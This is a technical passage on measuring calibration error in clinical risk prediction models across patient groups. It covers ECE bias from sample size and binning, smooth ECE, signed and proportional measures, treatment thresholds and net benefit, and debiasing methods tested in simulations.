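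The formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to how large it is. With 500 patients and ten bins, the second term is 0.17, about five times the chance error in the table for a 10% risk. Under the cube-root rule, if ten bins suit a group of 500, about 27 suit a group of 10,000, so the best estimate for each group uses different bins. The chance ECE would then be 0.034 in the small group and 0.012 in the large one, which narrows the false disparity only from 0.026 to 0.021. To equalize the chance error, the auditor would need the same number of patients per bin, and therefore 200 bins in the large group. Those finer bins would reveal errors in the large group that the small group's ten bins would conceal.

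Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many bins a test can use and still detect miscalibration of a given size. The result applies to models that predict a whole distribution for a continuous quantity, such as length of hospital stay. With n observations and miscalibration of size ε, the maximum is n²ε⁴ / 21.6 bins if the test's false alarm and miss rates may add up to 10%. For ε = 0.127, that is about 300 bins with 5,000 observations but only three with 500, because the limit grows with the square of n. These figures don't carry over to yes-or-no outcomes, but they show how quickly a test loses resolution as groups get smaller.

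### Groups that fill different bins

Two groups of the same size can also have different ECEs for reasons unrelated to calibration. For example, 2,000 younger patients might have predicted risks that are all under 10% and average 2%, while 2,000 older patients have risks spread evenly between 0 and 50%. With ten equal-width bins, all the younger patients fall into the lowest bin, while the older patients fill five. If the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, the expected ECE is about 0.0025 for the younger group and 0.016 for the older group, about six times as high.

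The younger group's ECE could be low even if the model were seriously miscalibrated. Suppose the model predicts a 1% risk for half of the group when their true risk is 3%, and 3% for the other half when their true risk is 1%. The model ranks the two halves in the wrong order, but the ECE is still close to zero, because with one bin it measures only calibration-in-the-large. The bins that add noise to the older group's ECE can therefore also hide errors in the younger group. Binning can hide errors in this way in any group where the outcome is rare.

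Equal-mass bins within each group would solve the concealment problem by dividing the younger patients into ten bins of 200, but they would not equalize the noise. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.008 in the younger group and 0.022 in the older, because the variance of observed frequencies is proportional to p(1 − p), which grows as risk approaches 50%. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins less biased than equal-width ones, but they studied one population at a time. When outcome rates differ between groups, the bias differs too under either scheme.

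### Jumps when scores cross a bin edge

Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 9.9%, and 8 of them have the outcome, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 10.1%, and 12 have it. With a bin edge at 10%, each bin has a gap of 1.9 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, and the ECE is 0.019. If a software update adds 0.2 points to every score, all 200 patients fall into the 10–20% bin, where the mean prediction is 10.2% and the observed frequency is 10%. The ECE drops to 0.002, although each prediction has barely changed. When scores are rounded to whole percentages, many patients sit exactly on a bin edge, and two programs that put edge scores in different bins can compute different ECEs from the same data.

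Bin edges are not the only problem, because the true calibration error can also jump when predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which half of people always have the outcome and the other half never do. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicts 49.9% for those who never have the outcome and 50.1% for those who always do, its true calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499. With equal-width bins, the binned error is about 0.5 when the number of bins is even, because there is then an edge at 50%, and about 0 when it is odd. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar example to argue that the binned and true errors are quite different measures.

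*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) attributes the jump to the distance used to define true calibration error. The error equals the total variation distance between the distribution of actual score and outcome pairs and the distribution that would arise if outcomes occurred with exactly the predicted probabilities. Total variation ignores how close two scores are, so 9.9% is as different from 10.1% as it is from 90%. This suits a score with a few fixed values but not one that varies continuously.

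Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the average amount by which a model's predictions would have to change to make it perfectly calibrated, a distance that does take closeness into account. In their example this distance is 0.001, since moving every prediction back to 50% is enough. For auditors who must use binned ECE, they recommend shifting all the bin edges by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper limit on the distance. With ten equal-width bins this adds 0.10, several times the ECEs of 0.02 to 0.04 that auditors of a clinical model would be comparing.

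How often these jumps matter is uncertain. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared the binned ECE of image classifiers with a continuous version that smooths the scores, and the two tracked each other closely. The extreme examples require the outcome rate to go from 0 to 1 within a tiny range of scores, which doesn't happen with clinical risk models. But ordinary edge effects, like the fall from 0.019 to 0.002 above, can arise from chance variation in a few hundred patients.

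### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with kernel smoothing, in which each patient counts fully at their own score and gradually less at scores farther away. The similarity to ECE is clear when both are written in terms of s_i, a patient's predicted risk, and y_i, the outcome:

ECE = Σ_b | (1/n) Σ_(i in b) (y_i − s_i) |

smooth ECE = ∫ | (1/n) Σ_i K_h(t, s_i) (y_i − s_i) | dt

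The weight K_h(t, s_i) is a bell curve centred on the patient's score, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Błasiok and Nakkiran reflect the curve at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the possible range of risks. With these weights, moving a patient's score from 9.9% to 10.1% changes the result only slightly. In one demonstration they shifted scores by at most 0.05, up for people with the outcome and down for people without it. The ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31, while the smooth ECE hardly changed.

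The bandwidth acts like a bin width, and widening it never raises the smooth ECE, just as merging bins never raises the binned ECE. To avoid leaving the choice to the analyst, Błasiok and Nakkiran use the bandwidth that equals the calibration error it produces. Because the error never rises as the bandwidth grows, there is exactly one such value, which a computer finds by repeatedly halving the search interval. They report that value as the smooth ECE. If it is 0.02, the method has smoothed over about two percentage points of predicted risk.

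Their main guarantee is that the smooth ECE always lies between d/2 and 2√d, where d is the distance from calibration, so it can't be large if a model is close to calibrated or small if the model is far from calibrated. But the range is wide enough that if two groups both have a d of 0.01, the guarantee allows a smooth ECE of 0.005 in one and 0.2 in the other. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure that uses only scores and outcomes can give a much tighter guarantee, because the distance also depends on which patients received which scores. The guarantee is therefore more useful for judging whether one group is close to calibrated than for comparing groups.

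The bandwidth rule is automatic, but several choices remain.

- **One bandwidth or several.** Applied to each group separately, the rule smooths a small or badly calibrated group more than a large, well calibrated one. The auditor can use the same bandwidth for all groups, but must then choose it.
- **The scale.** Two points of predicted risk are a small difference at 40% and a large one at 2%. Błasiok and Nakkiran extend the method to other scales, including log-odds, which spreads out the low risks.
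- **Overriding the rule.** *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), on language models, uses their software with a bandwidth fixed at 0.05 for its plotted curves. In a clinical plot, patients with a predicted risk of 10% would then count about a fifth as much as patients with 2% in the estimate at 2%.

Smooth ECE also has a sample-size bias, which the folded-normal calculation can estimate from the smoothed gaps as it does from bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly between 0 and 20%, the calculation gives a smooth ECE of roughly 0.018 for 500 patients and 0.007 for 10,000. The false disparity between groups of these sizes is about 0.011, less than half the 0.026 for ten bins, but the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. This agrees with Błasiok and Nakkiran's theorem on sample size, under which halving both the bandwidth and the permitted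 estimation error takes eight times as many patients.

They add that smoothing is unnecessary when a model gives only a few distinct predictions, and use Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10% as an example. Many bedside scores also give only a few distinct predictions, because clinicians add up points and look up the risk in a table. An auditor can then compare predicted and observed risk at each value without choosing bins, although chance still inflates the average gap.

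For other models, how much the choice between measures matters depends on how smooth the calibration curve is. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) studies a related measure, the smooth calibration error, which is the largest weighted average of y − s over all weights that change only gradually with the score. If the calibration curve has a limited slope, this measure and the true calibration error bound each other, so when one is near zero, the other is too.

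### Estimating only the direction of the error

*V-ECE* (2026) avoids folding in a different way. It shows that estimating the average absolute gap requires only the direction of the gap at each score, not the height of the calibration curve, because the absolute gap |c(s) − s| equals the gap multiplied by +1 or −1, according to its direction. The analyst can estimate the direction from some of the patients, then average +(y − s) or −(y − s) over the others. Those other patients played no part in choosing the signs, so their chance errors are as likely to lower the result as to raise it. For a perfectly calibrated model, the estimate averages zero, whatever the size of the group.

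The bias now comes from wrong signs, each of which makes a gap subtract from the total instead of adding to it. *V-ECE* shows that the bias depends on how often the sign is wrong, weighted by the size of the gap at those scores. In the earlier example, the model is wrong by two points in each of ten bins. If half of each group is used to choose the signs, then at a risk of 10% the sign is right about 63% of the time in the group of 500, and the estimate averages 0.005. In the group of 10,000, the sign is right about 93% of the time and the estimate averages 0.017. The ordinary ECE would have been 0.038 and 0.020. The new estimate makes the small group look better calibrated than the large one, so a parity audit that used it could miss real errors in small groups. A smooth curve would choose the signs more accurately than ten separate bins, but its accuracy would still be lower with fewer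 patients.

None of these methods can correct an outcome that was recorded wrongly, and adding patients does not help. Hanada and Futami study medical labels in which a doctor records the outcome in a fraction *a* of patients who don't have it and a fraction *b* of those who do. If the true frequency is *c*, the recorded frequency is *a* + (*b* − *a*)*c*. Suppose a model correctly predicts 10%, and doctors record the outcome in 1% of patients without it and 70% of those with it. The recorded frequency is then 7.9%, and the model appears to overestimate risk by 2.1 points. In another group where doctors record 90% of true cases and the other figures are the same, the recorded frequency is 9.9%, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. Subtracting *a* from the recorded frequency and dividing by *b* − *a* recovers the true 10% in both groups. The correction requires estimates of *a*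 and *b* for each group, and it assumes that recording errors don't depend on the predicted risk, which is false if doctors test high-scoring patients more thoroughly.

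## What the absolute value hides: overestimation and underestimation

Larger samples and better bins bring an estimated calibration error closer to its true value, but even the true value has no sign, so it can't distinguish overestimation from underestimation. Suppose two new groups, A and B, have 1,000 patients each, and doctors give a treatment when the predicted ten-year risk is at least 7.5%. The model predicts 6% for everyone in group A, but 9% would have the outcome without treatment. It predicts 9% for everyone in group B, where 6% would. Both groups have an ECE of 0.03, so the parity gap is zero. Yet doctors treat everyone in group B, whose true risk is below the threshold, and no one in group A, whose true risk is above it.

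### Undertreatment and overtreatment

Suppose the treatment is a statin and the outcome a heart attack or stroke. In their statin study, Pfohl and colleagues assumed that a moderate-intensity statin lowers every patient's ten-year risk by the same proportion, 27.5%. Without treatment, group A then has about 25 heart attacks or strokes, out of 90, that a statin would have prevented. In group B, the statin prevents 16 or 17 of 60 events, but 1,000 people take it for ten years and 940 of them would have stayed well anyway. Not treating group A does severe harm to a few people, while treating group B puts a small burden on many.

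The threshold determines how these harms compare. A doctor who treats from a risk of 7.5% accepts the drawbacks of treating 1,000 people in return for preventing about 21 events (27.5% of 75). Group A therefore avoids those drawbacks but misses 25 prevented events, while group B accepts them to prevent only about 17. Each group has a net loss equivalent to about four events, but the losses are equal only because 7.5% lies halfway between 6% and 9%. Group A would lose five times as much as group B for a safer drug with a threshold of 6.5%, and the reverse would be true for a more burdensome drug with a threshold of 8.5%. If the threshold were below 6% or above 9%, neither error would change a decision.

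Doctors can disagree widely about this balance for a single treatment. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery between 5% and 40%. A surgeon with a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, while one with a 40% threshold accepts up to three for every two cancers treated. Underestimating risk is therefore much worse than overestimating it for the first surgeon, but only slightly worse for the second.

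Overestimating risk can greatly increase the number of people selected for treatment. *Calibration* describes a validation of two heart risk models in 2 million UK patients, in which the models ranked patients almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776). At a risk threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

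A model that correctly predicts untreated risk will still appear to overestimate if doctors treat patients because of their scores, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out. If group B's untreated risk had been 9%, a statin would have lowered the observed frequency to 6.5%, close to the 6% in the example. An analyst who then lowered the scores to 6.5% would withdraw the statin from people who needed it. Effective treatment can't explain group A's underestimate, because it lowers the observed frequency.

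### Signed measures and how they cancel

Several common measures keep the sign of the error. Calibration-in-the-large, defined here as observed frequency minus mean prediction, is +0.03 in group A and −0.03 in group B. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio divides the number of events by the number the model predicted, so values above 1 mean underestimation. The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every patient's predicted log-odds, makes the mean prediction match the observed frequency, so a positive intercept also means underestimation.

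These three measures describe only the average. The calibration slope, the coefficient β in the logistic calibration curve, describes the spread of the predictions. With a slope below 1, predictions are too extreme, so the model underestimates low risks and overestimates high ones. A slope above 1 means the opposite.

Here are groups A and B beside two others, C and D, with equal numbers of patients at each score.

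| Group | Predicted → observed | ECE | Observed minus predicted | O:E ratio | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% → 9% | 0.030 | +0.030 | 1.50 | +0.44 | none |
| B | 9% → 6% | 0.030 | −0.030 | 0.67 | −0.44 | none |
| C | 9% → 6%; 20% → 23% | 0.030 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.66 |
| D | 5% → 3%; 10% → 14%; 20% → 18% | 0.027 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 |

The three average measures separate A from B, which ECE cannot do. But they show no error in group C, although the model is off by three points for every patient in it and, at a threshold of 7.5%, half of them receive a treatment they don't need. ECE and the slope both detect that error, and the slope also shows that the predictions are too close together. The slope does not exist for A and B, because fitting a line requires at least two different scores. Neither the average measures nor the slope detects the error in group D, where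 the model overestimates at both ends and underestimates in the middle. *Calibration* likewise warns that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a good calibration curve.

Group C's pattern occurs in practice. When Pfohl and colleagues trained models with a heavy penalty for unequal error rates between groups, the predictions bunched around the average risk, so the models overestimated risk for patients below the average and underestimated it for those above. A model can also be wrong in both height and spread. *Calibration* describes a model for blocked coronary arteries that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 in 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predicted odds were about 2.8 times too high overall, and its predictions were too extreme.

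ECE and calibration-in-the-large are more informative together than either is alone. Call the part of the ECE from bins where the model underestimates "under", and the rest "over". Then

under + over = ECE, and under − over = observed minus predicted.

For ADNEX, the O:E ratio of 1.23 and the 49% of women with cancer imply that predictions were about nine percentage points too low on average. The ECE was 0.091, so nearly all the error was underestimation. In group C, overestimation and underestimation contribute 0.015 each. An auditor can report both parts for each group without further data, but neither includes errors that cancel within a bin.

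Signed errors for each bin would show the pattern in all four groups and avoid the sample-size bias that comes from taking absolute values. They are still imprecise in small groups. With 200 patients instead of 1,000, the 95% interval around group A's three-point gap would be about ±4 points, too wide to rule out zero.

Overestimation and underestimation can also cancel out between kinds of patients rather than between scores. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses decision trees to sort patients into "pockets" with similar predictors of the outcome, then estimates the signed error in each. In public synthetic data, with a risk score converted to a prediction of illness, the audit detected no overall error but found underestimation in a pocket with a third of the patient-years and overestimation elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in the underestimated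 pocket, and a gap between groups remained within it.

Some researchers already check for this problem. *Peeking into a black box, the fairness and generalizability* used calibration-in-the-large to look for over- and underestimation by demographic group, but cautioned that uneven errors can average out. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions* gave each group of cancer patients a "calibration factor", the difference between mean predicted and mean observed risk of an emergency department visit. The study then used calibration curves to look for subtler errors.

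A reader must also check whether an audit subtracts observed from predicted risk or the reverse. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* takes predicted minus observed, so its positive errors are overestimates, the opposite of the convention above. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, describes a positive calibration intercept as a sign of overestimation. As Van Calster and colleagues define the intercept, a positive value means underestimation, so a clinician who followed the guide would correct the predictions in the wrong direction.

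### Errors near the decision threshold

ECE counts a three-point error equally at every risk, but an error changes a treatment decision only when the predicted and true risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose patients are treated when their predicted risk is above 7.5%. If a model predicts 50% for a whole group whose true risk is 53%, the ECE is 0.03, but every decision is right. In another group, the model predicts the true risk for 90% of patients but predicts 6% for the other 10%, whose true risk is 9%. This group's ECE is only 0.003, a tenth of the first group's, yet 10% of its patients wrongly go untreated.

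Signed averages have the same limitation, and so does maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. *KAISEN* (2026) computed expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error for 1,248 group-level results from clinical risk models. The mean gap in the worst bin was 0.341, about five times the mean ECE. *KAISEN* concludes that ECE alone understates the worst errors and can single out the wrong patient characteristic. Some of the difference is probably noise from bins with few patients.

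Net benefit is the share of patients whom doctors correctly treat, minus the share they treat unnecessarily multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 7.5%, the multiplier is 0.081. In group B, the model's net benefit is 0.06 − 0.94 × 0.081, or −0.016, which is worse than treating no one. In group A, doctors following the model treat no one, so its net benefit is zero, while treating everyone would give +0.016. Van Calster and colleagues call a model harmful when its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. By that definition, this model is harmful in both groups.

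Pfohl and colleagues found that, in their heavily penalized models, miscalibration at the threshold generally reduced net benefit more than poorer ranking (a lower AUROC) did. Moving each group's threshold to the score where its true risk equaled the intended risk recovered most of the difference in net benefit.

When a treatment has no single agreed threshold, an auditor can average over a range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) compares groups on a loss weighted over decision thresholds, then splits the gap between groups into two parts. The part that remains after recalibrating the model within each group comes from differences in how well the model separates patients, and the rest is the calibration gap. In a public subsample of eICU, an intensive-care database, calibration was far worse for African American patients, and this outweighed the difference in separation.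 The calibration gap was much smaller in the full data, which is a reason for caution about group comparisons in small public extracts.

### Absolute and proportional error

A gap of 0.02 doubles a 2% risk but changes a 20% risk by only a tenth. Calibration errors on the absolute scale are the same in both cases, which can disadvantage groups where the outcome is less common.

Multicalibration, a criterion that applies to many overlapping groups at once, has this property. It requires the gap between mean predicted risk and observed frequency to be at most α in every group and bin. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, for example, set α at 0.01 for every group, which is half of a 2% risk and a fiftieth of a 50% risk. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, propose limiting the error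 as a fraction of the observed frequency instead. A model is proportionally multicalibrated if, for every group a and bin b,

|o_ab − p_ab| / o_ab ≤ α,

where o_ab is the observed frequency and p_ab the mean prediction. The definition exempts bins that hold only a tiny share of a group.

The preprint *Proportional Multicalibration* (2022) shows the effect of making the tolerance proportional to the true risk. With an ordinary tolerance of 0.05, patients with a predicted risk of 90% may have a true risk between 85% and 95%, an error of up to about 6% of the true risk. At a predicted risk of 30%, the true risk may be 25%, an error of 20%. Two groups with the same predicted risk of 10% could have true risks of 5% and 15%, a threefold difference. Under a proportional tolerance of 0.05, the ratio between the two groups' true risks can't exceed 1.05/0.95, or about 1.11, at any level of risk.

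To achieve this, an algorithm searches for a group and bin whose proportional error exceeds α, shifts all the predictions there by the gap between predicted and observed risk, and repeats until it finds none. It skips bins with a very low observed frequency, because dividing by a number near zero makes the proportional error very large. The protection therefore doesn't cover bins where the outcome is rarest, which is where proportional errors are easiest to make.

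La Cava and colleagues tested the algorithm on models predicting hospital admission, using 173,561 emergency department records. Admission rates ranged from 10% for Hispanic women to 48% for American Indian and Alaska Native men, and were higher where ethnicity was unknown. They applied the algorithm to a logistic regression and a random forest over 100 random splits of the data. AUROC changed by less than 0.1%. The largest proportional error in any group and bin fell by 40% for the logistic regression and 79% for the random forest, and the measure of differences between groups at the same score fell by 27% for both.

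The algorithm had lower proportional error than ordinary multicalibration in most splits, but the margin was modest when each method used its best settings. With logistic regression, the median largest error was 0.29 for the algorithm and 0.33 for multicalibration. With the random forest, it was 0.33 and 0.36. After the repair, the worst group and bin still had an error of about 30% of the observed frequency, although the tolerances tested were 10% or less. Chance probably explains part of that error, since it is the largest of many estimates.

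Proportional error still has no sign. It is also asymmetric because the observed frequency is in the denominator. Underestimation cannot exceed 100%, while overestimation has no limit. Group A's error is 3/9, or 33%, and group B's is 3/6, or 50%, so the groups no longer tie, and the overtreated group ranks as worse off.

Whether absolute or proportional error is more useful depends on the purpose. If a statin prevents 27.5% of events, two extra points of risk mean 5.5 more preventable events per 1,000 patients, whether the risk rises from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 22%. The error in estimated benefit therefore depends on the absolute error in risk. Proportional error is more useful when patients compare their risk with someone else's, or when a hospital uses scores to allocate scarce places among mostly low-risk people.

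### Error against the true risk and error relative to other groups

One correction for everyone can repair a calibration error that all groups share, but an error that differs between groups needs a separate correction for each. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, measure the two problems separately:

- **Absolute calibration error** in group k: the average of (ĉ_k(s) − s)²
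- **Relative calibration error** in group k: the average of (ĉ_k(s) − ĉ(s))²

Here ĉ_k(s) is the group's fitted calibration curve and ĉ(s) is the curve for the whole population. Each measure also has a signed version, which omits the square. A positive value of the first means that the model underestimates risk, and a positive value of the second means that the group's outcome rate is higher than the population's at the same score.

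For a model of 30-day readmission at Stanford's hospitals, the signed absolute errors were all negative, so the model slightly overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. The signed relative errors were positive for Hispanic and White patients (+0.0017 and +0.0009), meaning the model overestimated their risk by less than it did for the population as a whole. Black patients had the largest overestimate, 0.0074. Pfohl and colleagues call these errors small, and in absolute terms they are, but that overestimate is about an eighth of Black patients' 5.8% readmission rate. The test set held only about 780 Black patients, so chance alone could produce an error of that size.

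When the same researchers penalized unequal predictions between groups, relative errors sometimes appeared that were unrelated to the changes in absolute error. Auditing one kind of error therefore does not replace auditing the other.

Relative calibration error is trivially zero when groups have no scores in common, as with groups A and B, just as sufficiency is trivially met. It also depends on group size. If 900 patients in one group have a true risk of 10% and 100 in another have 15%, all with the same score, their combined risk is 10.5%. The larger group's signed relative error is −0.5 points and the smaller group's is +4.5, although each group's risk differs from the other's by five points. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoids the size problem by comparing the two groups' outcomes directly at each score. Its summary across scores still gives only the net difference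 when the direction of the difference varies from score to score.

The word "absolute" has caused confusion. In the 2020 study it means "against the true risk", as opposed to "relative to the population", and the formula contains a square. In their 2022 statin study, Pfohl and colleagues use the same name for the average absolute distance from the calibration curve. Matos and colleagues, citing the 2022 version, correctly note the criticism that it treats overestimation and underestimation alike, since an average of absolute distances is the same in groups A and B. But in their table of clinical examples, they say that parity in this measure assesses whether models consistently overestimated or underestimated risk. Only the signed version from 2020 shows direction, and positive and negative errors can cancel out in it. In the 2022 study, direction was visible in the fitted calibration curves,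 which showed modest overestimation in every racial and ethnic group.

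## What simulation studies show about groups of different sizes

In an audit on patient data, nobody knows the true calibration error, so an ECE of 0.037 may reflect a poor model or merely a small group. Roelofs and colleagues use simulations in which they choose the distribution of predicted risks and the calibration curve, so they can calculate the true error. They then generate a thousand data sets of a given size and estimate the calibration error in each. The bias at that size is the average estimate minus the true error.

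### Debiasing and the search for a bin count

Petersen and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with fairness audits in mind. They drew predicted risks uniformly from 0 to 1 and generated outcomes in two ways. In the calibrated case, a patient's true risk equalled the predicted risk s. In the miscalibrated case, it was s², so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had a true risk of 25%. The average gap between predicted and true risk is zero in the calibrated case and 1/6 (about 0.167) in the miscalibrated case. They repeated each experiment 100 times at each of several sample sizes.

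ECE and adaptive calibration error, both with 15 bins, were too high, especially for the calibrated model in small samples. Under the chance formula given earlier, a perfectly calibrated model with 15 bins and evenly spread risks has an expected ECE of about 0.054 in 500 patients and 0.012 in 10,000.

Petersen and colleagues reduced this bias by combining two corrections from earlier work. One is debiasing, which meteorologists devised and Kumar and colleagues later analysed. It starts from the squared gap in each bin and subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance:

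debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × [ (p_b − o_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b) / (n_b − 1) ]

The symbols are the same as in the ECE formula, but for a single group. The square root of the sum is the debiased root-mean-square calibration error. The second term estimates σ², the amount that chance adds to a squared gap, which is c(1 − c)/n_b in a bin with true frequency c. Because the auditor doesn't know c, the estimate uses the observed frequency o_b instead, and dividing by n_b − 1 rather than n_b makes it correct on average.

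The correction reverses the ranking of groups A and B from the ECE example, which have 1,000 and 200 patients. Without it, their root-mean-square errors are 0.026 and 0.038. In group B's top bin, the squared gap is 0.0025 (five percentage points, squared), but with only 40 patients the expected contribution from chance is 0.0048, so the bin's corrected term is negative. Group B's total over all three bins is −0.0004, which the auditor has to replace with zero because a squared error can't be negative. Group B's corrected error is therefore zero, while group A's is 0.017.

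Group B's zero is weak evidence of good calibration. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated for group B, the corrected total would vary by about 0.0016 from sample to sample, which is the square of 0.04. A true error of three or four percentage points could therefore easily give a zero. Debiasing removes the systematic inflation but not the uncertainty from having only 200 patients.

Kumar and colleagues prove that debiasing reduces the number of patients needed, at least when there are many bins. To estimate the squared error to within half of its true value, the uncorrected method needs a sample proportional to the number of bins. The debiased method needs a sample proportional to the square root of that number, because the chance errors left after the subtraction partly cancel across bins. Going from 5 bins to 20 therefore quadruples the required sample without debiasing and doubles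 it with debiasing. In their experiments on image classifiers, debiasing clearly helped with 100 bins. With 10 bins, which is closer to clinical practice, it avoided the worst errors but was not clearly better overall.

The other correction chooses the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues start with two bins of equal size and increase the number one at a time until some bin has a lower outcome frequency than the bin below it. They use the last number of bins before this happens. A sensible model's calibration curve should never fall as predicted risk rises, so they treat any fall as noise from bins that have become too small. Petersen and colleagues apply the same rule with a faster search and require at least 10 patients in each bin. This minimum gives little protection when outcomes are rare, because at a risk of 2%, about 82% of ten-patient bins contain no events.

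Roelofs and colleagues tested the search and debiasing separately, on data simulated to resemble the output of ten image classifiers. The search had an average absolute bias about 30% smaller than debiasing, and it varied less. But debiasing was less biased when the simulated models were perfectly calibrated. Petersen and colleagues noticed that nobody had combined the methods, and in their simulation the combination performed better than ECE, adaptive calibration error and either correction alone.

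The simulation was an easy test of the search, however. Because s² is below s at every score between 0 and 1, the miscalibrated model overestimates risk everywhere, and errors within a bin never cancel. A search that chooses very few bins therefore misses almost none of the error. A model like the one for group D above, which overestimates at both ends of the range and underestimates in the middle, would be a harder test. The search would tend to choose fewer bins in a smaller group, and so hide more of that error there. Half of the simulated patients also had a predicted risk above 50%, so events were far more common than in most clinical data.

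Petersen and colleagues then applied the combined measure to Danish-led research that used a national registry of people aged 15 or over. They trained a model to predict a depression diagnosis from demographic information and tested it in groups of at least 2,000 people. Calibration was very good overall, with an error below 0.01, but some groups were clearly worse calibrated than others, and these tended to be small.

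Part of that pattern may come from how the researchers computed the group values. They drew 200 bootstrap samples from each group, calculated the debiased error in each, and reported the median. Bootstrapping treats a group's observed frequencies as the true ones, including any chance errors. Debiasing then subtracts the noise that resampling added but leaves the noise that was already in the data. With ten bins and risks near 50%, a perfectly calibrated group of 2,000 would get a value of about 0.035 by this method, and a group of 50,000 about 0.007. The small groups may be worse calibrated too, but we can't tell from the bootstrap medians. The researchers also sampled equal numbers of people with and without a diagnosis, so a predicted risk of 50% in their data set corresponds to a much lower risk in the general population.

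### Why smooth curves are biased too

The integrated calibration index (ICI) and smooth ECE don't use bins, but they still have sample-size bias. The height of a smooth curve at a predicted risk of 10% is estimated mostly from patients with predicted risks near 10%. The fewer of these patients there are, the farther the curve tends to be from the true one by chance. Because the ICI averages absolute differences, this chance error raises it on average.

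Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured this in two sets of simulations. In one, the log-odds of the outcome were x + a·x², where x is a normally distributed patient characteristic, but the prediction model used only x. In the other, the model omitted an interaction between two characteristics that was part of the true log-odds. They varied the strength of the omitted term, fitted each model to 1,000 simulated patients, and assessed it in new samples of 250 to 4,000. They also assessed the true model, whose ICI is zero. For every fitted model, they calculated the true ICI by numerical integration. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times with three kinds of smoother.

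For the true model, the estimated ICI averaged 0.025 with local regression, 0.023 with cubic splines and 0.018 with a generalized additive model, although the correct value was zero. The smoothers differ because a stiffer curve follows chance variation less closely. But a stiffer curve does not always reduce bias. Roelofs and colleagues found that a bin-free method based on kernel smoothing had the least bias when the model was perfectly calibrated, but much more than the binned methods with realistic calibration curves and scores.

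Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two ways to correct the ICI. Both need only the estimated gap at each patient's predicted risk and its standard error, which standard software reports with the curve.

The **plug-in method** treats the estimated gap as the true gap, calculates how much folding would inflate it in a repeat study, and subtracts that amount. In the local version, the analyst does this for each patient and replaces any negative result with zero. In the global version, the analyst averages over patients first and replaces the average with zero if it is negative. Kumar and colleagues had already proposed much the same correction for the binned ECE, using random draws instead of a formula.

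The plug-in method corrects too little when calibration is good. Even if the true gap is zero, the estimated gap usually isn't, and taking the absolute value inflates a gap less the farther it is from zero. A repeat study adds its own noise to the noise already in the estimate, which doubles the variance and raises the average absolute gap by a factor of √2. The method therefore subtracts √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the bias. This agrees well with the simulations, in which the global version achieved reductions of 34% to 43%.

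The **inversion method** estimates the true gap as the one that would produce the observed gap on average. Even a true gap of zero produces an average observed gap of 0.80 standard errors, so any observed gap below this "noise floor" gives an estimate of zero. In group B's top bin, the noise floor is 5.5 points and the observed gap is 5, so local inversion estimates a gap of zero. Global inversion assumes that the true gaps across the whole curve are the observed gaps multiplied by a single factor between 0 and 1, and finds the factor that accounts for the observed ICI.

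The results below are for local regression. The last two columns cover 30 scenarios with miscalibrated models.

| Method | True model: average ICI (should be 0) | Miscalibrated models: average size of bias | Miscalibrated models: average distance from true ICI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0245 | 0.0087 | 0.0127 |
| Local plug-in | 0.0180 | 0.0044 | 0.0112 |
| Global plug-in | 0.0139 | 0.0026 | 0.0112 |
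| Local inversion | 0.0149 | 0.0030 | 0.0110 |
| Global inversion | 0.0083 | 0.0024 | 0.0124 |

Global inversion removed the most bias for the true model, about two-thirds. It could not remove all of it because corrected values can't go below zero, so their average stays positive. For miscalibrated models, it hardly improved the typical distance from the truth, since it made individual estimates more variable and sometimes overcorrected. With the generalized additive model, that distance was 10% larger than without correction. Global inversion was also the only method that substantially reduced E90, the 90th percentile of the gaps, from 0.046 to 0.015 for the true model. The local plug-in left E90 at 0.043, presumably because patients at that percentile have large observed gaps, which the method treats as mostly real.

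A second test used GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 patients with heart attacks, of whom 7% died within 30 days. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted one model to 8,830 patients and a deliberately poor one to only 500 of them. They then assessed both models in random samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000 patients, and repeated the whole process 100 times. The samples all came from the same population, so any trend in the results with sample size is bias.

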